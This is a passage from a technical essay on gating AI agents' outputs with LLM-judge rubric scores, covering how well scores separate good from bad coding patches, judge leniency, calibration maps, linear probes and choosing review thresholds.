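The same pattern is a problem for a gate on a strong agent, because the gate works only if the agent's failures score lower than its successes. For the strongest system, the average difference between the scores of good and bad patches was smaller than the shift of about 0.11 that comes from writing a new rubric. A threshold low enough to accept most of the system's good patches would probably also accept many of its bad ones.

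If passing and failing scores both followed bell curves, with the standard deviations found across all fifteen systems (0.182 and 0.286, respectively), a gap of 0.480 would give an AUROC of about 0.92. A gap of 0.062 would give about 0.57, which is close to guessing. The true values could be somewhat higher or lower, because real scores don't follow bell curves (many lie close to 1) and the spread may differ between systems.

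The strongest system failed on 20.8 per cent of its tasks. If its scores barely separate good patches from bad ones, escalating more patches will give reviewers more work, but about a fifth of the accepted patches will still be failures.

This problem doesn't show up in the average AUROC of 0.826, which compares patches from different systems. Many of the pairs match a good patch from a strong system with a poor one from a weak system. Someone who runs a single agent has to tell that agent's successes from its failures. Raghavendra and colleagues measured this for one model, Qwen3-32B, and found an AUROC of 0.886, but less than a quarter of that model's patches passed. The fifteen systems in the larger study date from June 2024 to December 2025, and the strongest ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The results for weaker systems are therefore a poor basis for setting a threshold for a newer, stronger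 agent.

### Errors in criteria, verdicts and labels

When a score and a test result disagree, the rubric may have the wrong criteria, the judge may have given a wrong verdict, or the test itself may be wrong. Three of the cases Gerek and colleagues examined illustrate these errors.

One system's patch scored 0.943 on the rubric even though its code could not be imported. The task was to let two functions in Astropy, a library for astronomers, accept data as bytes as well as text. The patch made that change but also left a stray fragment of code in another file, so the tests failed when they tried to import that file. The judge marked every integrity and runtime criterion as met, and none of those criteria explicitly required the changed files to be valid Python.

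The judge's input included the stray line, but little in the rubric directed it to look for such an error. A syntax checker would have found the error without running the program. A simple automatic check like this is worth adding before the rubric because it catches some failures that can still receive a high score.

**The same judge, using the same rubric, gave different scores to patches that made the same change.** In a task for Django, a framework for building websites, the solution was to change the default value of one setting. Four systems submitted patches that made only this change. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

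The difference came from four criteria whose verdicts depended entirely on the changed line. They carried 11 of the 21 points of weight, and the judge passed all four for three of the patches and failed all four for the other. Eight more systems made the same change but also edited other files, such as documentation. For each of the twelve patches, the judge either passed all four criteria or failed all four.

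The errors in these verdicts were therefore not independent. A single misread line lowered a patch's score by more than half of the possible points. Spreading the weight over many criteria gives little protection against such a mistake if the criteria all depend on the same fact.

In another Django task, a date field crashed when someone entered an extremely large year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems handled the error the way the program already handled other invalid dates, by returning the entered numbers as text. The reference patch instead returns the fixed text "0-0-0". The tests require exactly that text, but the task description never mentions it.

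None of the fifteen patches passed. Nine scored 1.0, while the reference patch scored only 0.773. When scores are compared with outcomes, those nine count as failures the rubric missed, although they fix the crash the task describes.

Tests can also be too lenient. In a third Django task, nine of the fourteen patches passed, but one of the nine would have stopped the program from grouping certain database results correctly. The rubric covered that behaviour, which the tests didn't, and the patch scored 0.083. However, much of the deduction was undeserved, because other criteria required the reference patch's particular technique or received doubtful verdicts.

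Raghavendra and colleagues examined such disagreements more systematically on 100 tasks. They took patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 and had GPT-5 assess the criteria those patches failed. It classed 54 per cent of the failed criteria as useful, often because they pointed to a missed cause or an unhandled case, and 46 per cent as unhelpful, for instance because they were redundant or demanded too specific a solution. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this review was not independent. Still, the results suggest that some low scores on passing patches are real warnings and others are false alarms.

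Faulty tests are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 per cent). This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the auditors selected difficult tasks, but at least 16 per cent of all 500 tasks are affected. OpenAI later ran a similar audit on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

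These faults matter most for the strongest agents. The strongest of the fifteen systems failed on 104 tasks, 65 of which no system solved. If the tests for some of these tasks reject correct solutions, as in the date example, some of its high-scoring "failures" are good patches that a gate should accept. The gap of 0.062 could therefore understate how well the rubric separates good work from bad.

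Gerek and colleagues also compared systems on the same tasks and found that the failing patches of stronger systems still scored higher. Differences in which tasks each system failed therefore can't be the whole explanation. Faulty tests could still contribute, because on a task with a faulty test, stronger systems would be more likely to write a correct solution and earn a high score for it. Experts would need to review the failing patches to find out how much of the shrinkage comes from faulty tests.

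Tests and rubrics can also share an error, such as favouring the reference patch's approach, which makes the scores look more accurate than they are. Among passing patches, those written much like the reference scored 0.872 on average, compared with 0.777 for those written differently. The model that wrote the rubrics was also trained after the tasks and their solutions became public, so it may have memorised some of them. When the researchers counted only the passing patches written differently, the AUROC fell to 0.763. That is still far better than guessing, and it may be closer to what a team would see on private code.

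Each kind of error needs its own check. Repeated grading reveals only unstable verdicts. A reviewer who reads the rubric can spot criteria that are too demanding. To find missing criteria, an expert has to list the requirements without seeing the rubric, since reading the criteria doesn't show what the agent left out.

### Judges in other fields differ in leniency

Whether most customer support conversations pass or fail can depend on which judge grades them. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in 500 simulated conversations, and five judges graded the results with the same rubric. To pass, an agent had to bring the conversation to a suitable end, score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the procedure and for keeping to the company's rules, and claim no action it hadn't taken. It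 also had to pass automatic checks, such as whether it had used the required tools.

All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 as the best agent. But it passed in only 33.8 per cent of conversations when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and in 58.6 per cent when the judge was Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google. A company that used this rule to decide which conversations to escalate would escalate 66 per cent of them with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 41 per cent of the same conversations with Gemma.

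On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 84.2 per cent of conversations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study has no human verdicts to compare with, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 was too strict or Gemma too lenient.

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared a judge, GPT-5.4, with three human raters. They all rated a chatbot's answers to 43 student questions about postponing exams, scoring correctness from 0 to 2. The judge's average was 1.442 and the human average was 1.240. The judge matched the human consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers (kappa = 0.144). On a separate scale for whether the university's documents supported the answer, the averages were almost the same, at 1.667 and 1.632.

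The researchers then ran the chatbot's model in a configuration that produced better answers. The average human score for correctness rose to 1.434, and the judge now matched the consensus on 30 of the 43 answers, with a kappa of 0.463. The judge's scores improved much less than the human scores because it had been too generous to the weaker answers. This leniency is a problem for a gate meant to catch weak answers. But the study used only 43 questions and the configurations differed in several ways, so it can't show how general the effect is.

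One judge can be harsher than another on strong models but more lenient on weak ones, so shifting all its scores by a constant won't always make the two agree. Farinas and colleagues had three judges grade seven models, and the judges ranked them in largely the same order. But of the three judges, GPT-5.4 gave the best model the lowest score, 1.833, and the worst model the highest, 1.173. Another judge, Qwen3.5 397B, gave the worst model only 0.828.

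The same judge can be too generous on one criterion and too harsh on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared human scores with those from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations with voice agents for shops and telephone companies. One criterion was how often an agent still achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something. In the telephone-company conversations, the human score was 0.051, while the two judges gave 0.270 and 0.317. Another criterion was how often the agent obtained explicit confirmation before an action it couldn't undo, such as a cancellation. The human score for this was 0.993, while the judges gave 0.199 and 0.186.

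Singh and colleagues attribute the gap in safety scores partly to unclear wording in the rubric. When an agent passed a risky request to a human colleague, a judge could count this as either the safe choice or a failure to finish the task. A low score could therefore look like harsh judging when the unclear rubric caused it. The human scores come from one main annotator, but two others also gave high safety scores in the telephone conversations. The three disagreed much more about how often agents recovered from mishearing, so the size of the gap in recovery scores is less certain.

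The study compares averages for each measure, not verdicts on single conversations, so it can't show how well the judges would identify bad conversations. Even the ranking of the measures by score was less reliable than in the other studies. The judges' averages followed the human averages closely in the shop conversations, with correlations above 0.9, but much less closely in the telephone conversations, where the correlation for GPT-4.1 was only 0.295.

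### Evidence for the ranking, but not for the values

The coding study gives good evidence that rubric scores can rank patches for the same task. The customer-support and exam studies show that judges can agree fairly well on which models are better while disagreeing on how good they are. A gate also needs scores to be comparable across tasks, because it applies one threshold to answers from many tasks, often with a new rubric for each.

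An overly strict rubric may lower the scores of all the patches for a task without changing their order. If every task has the same threshold, a good patch for that task can then fall below it while a bad patch for another task stays above it. The AUROC of 0.826 averages comparisons within tasks, so it doesn't measure how well one threshold works across tasks.

Scores also depend on which model writes the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues had several models write rubrics for the same tasks, then used those rubrics to grade the developers' own patches. The average score was 0.67 with rubrics by Qwen3-32B and 0.87 with rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5. A threshold of 0.8 would fall between these averages, even though the patches were identical.

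A test result is only a pass or a fail, so it can't show which of these averages is closer to the true share of requirements met. For the same reason, Gerek and colleagues say that their comparison can't establish whether a score of 0.7 is nearer the truth than 0.6. Pass/fail labels can show how many of the patches with a given score pass, which is the information a calibration map uses.

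## Can a probability be obtained from the score, or from the judge?

A team can estimate the probability that an answer is correct from its score by checking how often labelled answers with each score were right and fitting a calibration map to the results. It can also ask the judge directly how likely the answer is to be correct. Asking the judge takes less work because it needs no labels, but without labels the team can't tell whether the judge's estimates are accurate.

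### Three ways to fit a map

The simplest method is binning. The team sorts its labelled answers into score bands and uses the share of correct answers in each band as the probability for any new answer that falls in it. In the invented data, 480 of the 500 answers in the top band were correct, so a new answer with a score near 0.95 gets a probability of 96 per cent. Scores near 0.85, 0.75 and 0.6 get 80, 50 and 15 per cent.

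Binning requires no assumption about how scores relate to correctness, but the probability it assigns jumps at the edge of each band. An answer that scores 0.79 gets a probability of 50 per cent, and one that scores 0.80 gets 80 per cent. Narrower bands would usually make the jumps smaller, but each band's probability would be estimated from fewer labels and so be less certain.

Platt scaling, also known as logistic scaling, fits a smooth curve instead. The version in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) is

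$$p = \sigma\big(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ turns the score $s$ into log-odds, and $\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ are those that make the known outcomes most likely. An $a$ above 1 spreads the scores further apart, and $b$ shifts them all up or down. If the scores are already calibrated, the fit gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves them unchanged.

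If we place every invented answer at the midpoint of its band, the best fit is $a = 1.91$ and $b = -2.14$. A score of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.735, so the fitted log-odds of being correct are $1.91 \times 1.735 - 2.14 \approx 1.17$, a probability of 76 per cent. The other three midpoints get 97, 49 and 20 per cent. The fitted probabilities differ a little from the observed shares because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't pass through all four shares.

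A score of exactly 1.0 has infinite log-odds, and good answers to a short checklist often score 1.0, so a team that uses this version has to cap its scores first, for example at 0.99. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, gives a version that uses the score itself instead of its log-odds, which avoids the problem.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It takes the observed shares of correct answers in order of score and merges two neighbouring groups wherever the second has a lower share than the first. Suppose we split the invented band from 0.8 to 0.9 into halves of 125 answers, with 104 correct in the lower half (83.2 per cent) and 96 in the upper half (76.8 per cent). Isotonic regression merges the halves and gives both a probability of 80 per cent. The result is a staircase, as in binning,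 but the labels determine where the steps are.

### Measuring the improvement

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between probability and outcome, is 0.10 for the invented data when the raw scores are set at the band midpoints. A good map from scores to probabilities should bring it close to zero.

The Brier score is the average of $(p - o)^2$ over single answers, where $p$ is the stated probability that the answer is correct and $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated probability of 0.9, a wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum and a correct one adds 0.01. A lower score is better.

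| Probability for each invented answer | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw score (band midpoint) | 0.10 | 0.140 |
| Platt scaling | 0.02 | 0.110 |
| Binning | 0.00 | 0.109 |
| 0.77 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.177 |

Always predicting 0.77 gives no calibration error but the worst Brier score, because the Brier score also measures how well predictions separate correct answers from wrong ones. A team should therefore report both measures.

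Binning's calibration error of zero in the table doesn't show that it would be well calibrated on new answers, because we test its probabilities against the same shares of correct answers that we used to set them. A fair test uses labelled answers that were not used in the fit. *Confidence scores for gated automation* does this by cross-fitting. It divides the labelled answers into ten groups with similar shares of correct answers, fits the curve on nine groups and applies it to the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once.

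### Choosing between the maps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that isotonic regression can correct patterns that Platt scaling's single logistic curve misses, but that it needs more labels to avoid overfitting to chance features of the sample.

If the eight labelled answers with the highest scores are all correct, and no two scores are equal, isotonic regression gives that range a probability of 100 per cent. Even if the true rate of correct answers there is 96 per cent, eight in a row will be correct 72 per cent of the time, so a small sample will often produce false certainty in the range where most answers get accepted. Platt scaling is less prone to this because answers with lower scores also shape its curve.

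Scaling-binning is a compromise that first fits a smooth curve and then replaces the curve's values with an average for each bin. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses it as one of its comparison methods.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared several maps on four benchmarks where judges decide which of two answers is better. A formula combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges into one probability, which a map then corrected. Li measured the result by log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome. Always forecasting 50 per cent gives a log loss of 0.69, and a perfect forecast gives zero.

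Li concludes that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take few distinct values, and calls Platt scaling the most robust default. For teams with enough labels, Li recommends beta calibration, a similar method with three parameters, with a penalty on large corrections.

This advice is sensible, but the measurements are weak support for it:

- Isotonic regression had a log loss of 0.001, the lowest value that Li's limits on the probabilities allow. Li attributes this to memorisation, but the setup tests each map on cases outside the fit, where overfitting should make the loss worse.
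- In one test, beta calibration raised accuracy from 74.1 to 99.9 per cent, although it left the order of the cases almost unchanged. The likeliest explanation is that nearly all the cases had the same label, so a map could succeed by predicting that label every time.
- In the same test, Platt scaling left the loss at 1.219. A properly fitted curve could hardly do worse than 0.69, because it can always set $a$ to zero and give every case the same probability.

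Platt scaling is preferable with few labels mainly because it has only two numbers to fit. Li also reports that beta calibration improves sharply at about 30 labels, but the labels were so one-sided that this number may not apply to other data.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

Using a single map from score to probability assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every task, which is doubtful when each task has its own rubric.

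Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. If the papers have some questions in common, the answers to those questions show which paper was harder. Item response theory is the statistical method for this. In its two-parameter form, the probability that work of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $c$ is

$$P(\text{met}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\theta - \beta_c)\big)$$

where $\beta_c$ is the criterion's difficulty and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates good work from bad.

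Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) used this approach to grade search results in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. Their main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, first compared documents found for the same query. These comparisons gave a fine ranking within each query but no common scale across queries. The judge then checked every document against the same five yes/no criteria, from "is the topic related?" to "does it treat the topic in depth?".

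The criterion requiring a direct answer has a difficulty of 0.71, so a document with a quality of 0.71 has a 50 per cent chance of meeting it. The same document has a 98 per cent chance of meeting the easiest criterion and a 9 per cent chance of meeting the hardest. Because the difficulties are the same for all queries, the verdicts on the criteria can be used to work out how far to shift and stretch each query's ranking scores to put them on a common scale.

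The correction for each query reduced the expected calibration error against the judge's own verdicts from 0.371 to 0.017. Agreement with the judge is a weak test, but Schmidt and colleagues also collected 7,080 grades from 46 people, and the error against those grades was 0.054. The correction also raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795, without changing the order of documents within each query.

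The scale measures relevance to a query, not correctness. The method also relied on criteria that every query shared. If agents write a new rubric for each task, as in the coding study by Gerek and colleagues, the rubrics may have no common criterion to link their scales. A team could add a few standard criteria to every rubric, but it would still need correctness labels to convert the common scale into a probability.

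*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) takes a simpler approach to comparability. It deals with questions whose answer options combine several statements, and its map uses each score together with its rank among the scores for the same question. A gate could use such a rank only if the agent produced several answers to each task.

### Predicting a human's score is a different task

Many studies of "judge calibration" fit maps to human scores instead of correctness labels. These maps predict the score a person would have given, so their output is a corrected score.

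Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, did this with cases from a South African public hospital. Three models scored diagnoses from 1 to 5 on accuracy and three other qualities, and their scores averaged about one point below those of expert panels. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic map to 330 panel scores for each model and quality.

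The maps removed the average difference, but they also narrowed the spread of scores, because they raised the low scores and couldn't raise any score above 5. The gap between the best and worst averages fell from 29 to 13 per cent. A threshold of 4 would therefore accept different answers before and after the correction.

A corrected score of 4 is still not a probability. Suppose panels always give one kind of answer a 4, and give another kind a 5 half the time and a 3 half the time. Both kinds have an expected score of 4, but if any score below 4 counts as a failure, the first kind never fails and the second fails half the time. To get a probability, the team has to define failure first, for instance as a patient-safety score of 2 or less, and then fit the map to yes/no labels for whether each answer failed.

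Human scores can also be poor evidence of correctness. When a second panel rescored 30 of the diagnoses, its accuracy scores correlated at only 0.40 with the first panel's, compared with 0.68 for the models' scores. The second panel didn't see the case records, and 30 cases is a small sample, but the score that "a human would give" evidently depends on which humans do the scoring. Senior specialists also reviewed the 20 cases in which the panels and the diagnosing models disagreed most, and Bassett and colleagues take the results as evidence that the models did better than the original panels.

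Even for predicting human scores, the right map depends on the number of labels. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that can fit curves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average error for a single answer started at 0.74:

| Correction | Error with 100 labelled answers | Error with 1,500 labelled answers |
|---|---:|---:|
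| Straight line | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| Neural network | 0.340 | 0.320 |

The straight line stopped improving after 100 answers, while the network continued to improve. However, the experiment used GPT-4's scores in place of human scores, and Morandi created the judge's scores by distorting GPT-4's with a formula. The formula included a curve that no straight line can undo, so part of the network's advantage came from the choice of formula.

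Morandi also warns against relying on a single measure of success. A correction that gives every answer the average human score gets the overall average exactly right but gives no information about any particular answer.

Quantile matching has a similar weakness. It converts each judge score to the human score at the same rank, so if 30 per cent of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the score that 30 per cent of human scores are at or below. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 maps from judge scores to human scores with four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, on five sets of human ratings. Fourteen of the maps were significantly better than the raw scores, and a form of quantile matching ranked best overall. But quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which answer. It would match the overall spread of human scores just as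 well if the judge had scored at random, so a good match is not evidence that high-scoring answers are correct.

### Asking the judge for a probability

Before relying on a judge's probability, a team has to check what it refers to, because a rubric judge's confidence usually concerns a verdict on one criterion. Suppose a judge finds that an answer meets ten essential criteria, and each verdict has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that the answer meets all ten is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, if the errors are independent, and 95 per cent if they always occur together. The coding study found verdicts that failed together because they depended on the same line of code, so neither assumption is safe, and it is better to ask directly whether the whole answer is correct.

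Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judge picks the better answer, so its confidence in the verdict is also its estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

The researchers obtained the judge's confidence in three ways. They asked the model to state it, asked for a verdict ten times and counted how often the most common one appeared, and read the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as its reply. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 49.7 per cent of cases, and its expected calibration error was 0.39 for stated confidence, 0.47 for repeated verdicts and 0.45 for word probabilities. Repeating the question didn't help, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict ten times.

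The results for stated confidence varied widely between models:

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Expected calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 |

Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so Mistral-Nemo's accuracy of 20.3 per cent suggests that the scoring counted undecided or inconsistent verdicts as wrong. That would exaggerate the overconfidence of the weakest judges. But even the most accurate judges had an error of 0.12, slightly more than that of the raw scores in the invented data.

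More accurate judges were generally better calibrated, and the newest ones tested date from mid-2025, so the study can't show how overconfident current judges are. Its results still show that a judge's stated probability, like any other score, needs checking against labels. If the stated probabilities rank answers well but are too high, the team can adjust them with Platt scaling.

### Reading the judge's internal states

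A judge's internal calculations may contain better evidence of a mistake than its stated confidence. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to predict something of interest.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. They took the activations at the last word of the judge's reply and chose the probe weights that gave the lowest Brier score on labelled verdicts. Most of the eight judges they tested were versions of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 to 109 billion parameters.

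The probes improved on stated confidence when the new cases resembled the training data. On held-out questions with objectively correct answers, the probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an expected calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the model's stated confidence. The probe also took far less computation than collecting ten verdicts for each case, because it needed only one.

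Radharapu and colleagues then tried the probes on two benchmarks that they hadn't used for training. On JudgeBench, the probes had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for all eight judges, though for one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, the difference was negligible. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the probes had a higher error for all eight. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the errors were:

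| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 |

The researchers attribute the reversal to the probes' cautious estimates, which were closer to the truth on hard cases but too low on easy ones. A judge that always reports about 95 per cent confidence will look well calibrated on a benchmark where it is right about 95 per cent of the time, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. Radharapu and colleagues argue that cautious estimates are desirable in medicine or law, where accepting a wrong answer can do serious harm. Such estimates would also send more correct answers to reviewers.

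A probe still needs labelled data. Radharapu and colleagues trained theirs on part of a set of about 23,000 labelled comparisons and tested it on the rest. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually provide for models they offer only as an online service. A probe is another map fitted to outcomes, but its input is thousands of numbers instead of a single score.

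### A map can't improve the ranking

That difference matters because a map that starts from a single score can't add information. If the map never decreases, it can't change the ranking except by creating ties. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration, even though some of the maps could have changed the order.

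Morandi's neural network raised a linear correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from 0.896 to 0.922. It did this by straightening a curved relationship. In principle, a network of this type can't reverse the order of two scores.

If the scores for the strongest system in the coding study contain no useful signal, a perfect calibration map would give every patch the same probability of being correct, about 79 per cent, which is the system's overall success rate. The team could use that figure to judge the risk of accepting patches unchecked, but it wouldn't help reviewers find the bad ones.

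Better discrimination requires new evidence, such as an automatic test, a probe or another judge. Even a bad judge can help if its errors are predictable. Li notes that on a yes/no question where both answers are equally likely, a judge that is right 30 per cent of the time is as informative as one right 70 per cent of the time, because one can reverse its verdicts. Li also found that calibrating a whole panel of judges usually gave a lower loss than keeping only the most accurate few, although the doubts about the labels apply to that result too.

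### A map holds only for the answers it came from

A map's probabilities depend on the mix of answers in the labelled sample. Suppose that, of the answers in the invented example that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, half were short calculations, of which 95 per cent were correct, and half were summaries, of which 65 per cent were correct. The map gives every answer an 80 per cent probability of being correct, which is right on average but too low for the calculations and too high for the summaries. The average will also fall if customers ask for more summaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes the same point about coding questions and creative writing, and notes that finding the difference requires labels for each kind of request.

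Changing the agent can have the same effect. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted an isotonic map for one version of a chatbot and tested it on others, using 4,961 real user prompts. They compared the map's predictions for each version with a small sample of reference scores, which came from GPT-5 rather than people. The average prediction was accurate for a near-copy of the original, a "premium" version and one with a reworked prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful version, the reference scores were on average 0.31 lower than the map predicted.

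In that case, Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new map or making no claim about the version's absolute quality. Their check is easy enough to repeat for every new version, but it measures only the average error. A map that is 10 points too high for half of the answers and 10 points too low for the rest would pass, so a team that uses the map in a gate should also compare predictions with outcomes for answers near the threshold.

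## Does a threshold need a probability, or is a ranking enough?

Whether a ranking is enough depends on what limits the number of reviews. If reviewers have time for a fixed number of answers, a ranking is enough. If the failure rate among accepted answers has to stay below a ceiling, the team also needs labelled answers to measure that rate. If the team wants to weigh the burden of reviews against the harm from errors, it has to know how likely an answer with a score at the threshold is to fail.

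The invented data show what each threshold would do:

| Threshold | Answers escalated | Failures escalated | Failures accepted | Accepted failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 230 | 23.0% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 85 | 145 | 16.1% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 160 | 70 | 9.3% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 210 | 20 | 4.0% |

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose reviewers can check 250 of the 1,000 answers. They should check the 250 with the lowest scores, which are all the answers below 0.8. As Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge*, only the order of the scores matters for this decision, so the scores don't need to be calibrated. If answers tie at the cut-off, which is common with a short checklist, the reviewers choose among the tied answers at random.

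The ranking does have to hold across all the tasks that share the reviewers, which the AUROC in the coding study didn't measure.

Gulati and Wunder also show how the failures that reviewers catch determine the failures that remain:

$$\text{accepted failure rate} = \text{overall failure rate} \times \frac{1 - \text{failure recall}}{1 - \text{share reviewed}}$$

In the invented data, 250 reviews catch 160 of the 230 failures, a recall of 69.6 per cent. The formula gives $0.23 \times 0.304 / 0.75$, or 9.3 per cent, as in the table. When two scores are used to pick the same number of reviews from the same answers, the one with the higher recall therefore always leaves the lower failure rate among the rest.

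AUROC is a less direct guide because, for a given overall failure rate, it depends only on the average failure recall over every possible number of reviews. A team that can check only 5 per cent of answers gains nothing from a score's high failure recall when reviewers check 80 per cent.

Gulati and Wunder found an example of this with three open models that judged their own solutions to maths problems. They ranked the solutions in two ways, by the probability the model gave to the verdict "yes" and by the output of a probe trained on the model's activations. For one model, Qwen2.5, on a set of school problems, the AUROCs didn't establish a difference between the two rankings. But when 5 per cent of the solutions were reviewed, the probe's ranking caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. It caught more in all six combinations of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 points.

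A ranking by score is not enough when errors differ in cost. Suppose one answer has a 30 per cent chance of causing a $20 error, and another has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $200 error. The expected losses are $6 and $20, so the last available review should go to the second answer, although it is more likely to be correct. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that limited reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. Calculating that saving requires a probability for each case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer could fix the error.

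### A ceiling on the accepted failure rate

Suppose a company wants at most 10 per cent of its accepted answers to be wrong. A threshold of 0.8 meets this limit and accepts 750 answers. If the limit is 5 per cent, the company needs a threshold of 0.9, which accepts only 500. It can measure these error rates directly from labelled answers, so a score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean an 80 per cent chance of being correct.

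*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals for classifiers that may decline to answer: the lowest total loss, the most accepted answers under a failure ceiling, and the fewest failures for a required coverage. For all three, the best rule accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. Any score that puts the cases in the same order can replace the expected loss, as long as the cut-off is adjusted to match. But the ranking alone doesn't determine the cut-off, and setting it requires either a coverage target or measured outcomes.

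The best rule may require choosing at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. Suppose the ceiling is 7 per cent and the judge gives only four different scores, one for each band in the table. A threshold of 0.9 is stricter than necessary and 0.8 is too lenient. The company could accept a random 115 of the 250 answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, of which about 23 would be wrong. It would then have about 43 failures among 615 accepted answers, or 7.0 per cent.

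The theory assumes that the score puts cases in the right order. If it doesn't, a stricter threshold can raise the failure rate among accepted cases, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns, so a team should measure that rate at every threshold it considers.

### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the accepted failure rate at every coverage. In the invented data, the rate is 4.0 per cent at 50 per cent coverage, 9.3 at 75, 16.1 at 90 and 23.0 at 100. The threshold for a given failure ceiling corresponds to the highest coverage at which the curve is still below that ceiling.

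The area under the curve is the average accepted failure rate over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. The area for the invented data is 0.077 if answers within each band are in random order. Escalating answers at random would give 0.23, the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking would give 0.029. Because the area depends on how often the agent fails, it is poorly suited to comparing scores for agents with different success rates. It also averages over levels of coverage that a team may never use, so the curve near the intended threshold is more informative.

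The curve depends only on the ranking, not on calibration, as *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes.

In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested an agent whose confidence scores ranked its decisions well despite imperfect calibration. At each step, a fast model called Jev picks an action, such as using a tool or ending the task, from a list and returns a confidence score. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, a larger language model takes over the step. These scores don't come from a rubric, but the threshold works the same way as one for rubric scores.

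Jev's expected calibration error was 0.129, slightly worse than the 0.10 of the raw scores in the invented data. But the area under its risk–coverage curve was only 0.019, compared with 0.145 for random escalation. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent made 251 decisions without the larger model. Of these, 250 were valid and the other did no harm. The agent completed 95 of 100 tasks, compared with 88 for the larger model on its own, and made 73 per cent fewer calls to the larger model.

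Wu and Lim tried five thresholds on these tasks, so they didn't need to know what probability a confidence of 0.5 represented. The ranking was less useful for other decisions, though. On a separate benchmark, Jev chose the right function in 98.4 per cent of cases, but it was right in only 52.0 per cent when deciding whether to call a function at all. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.778, so some would have passed even a threshold of 0.7.

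### Chow's rule and the cost of an error

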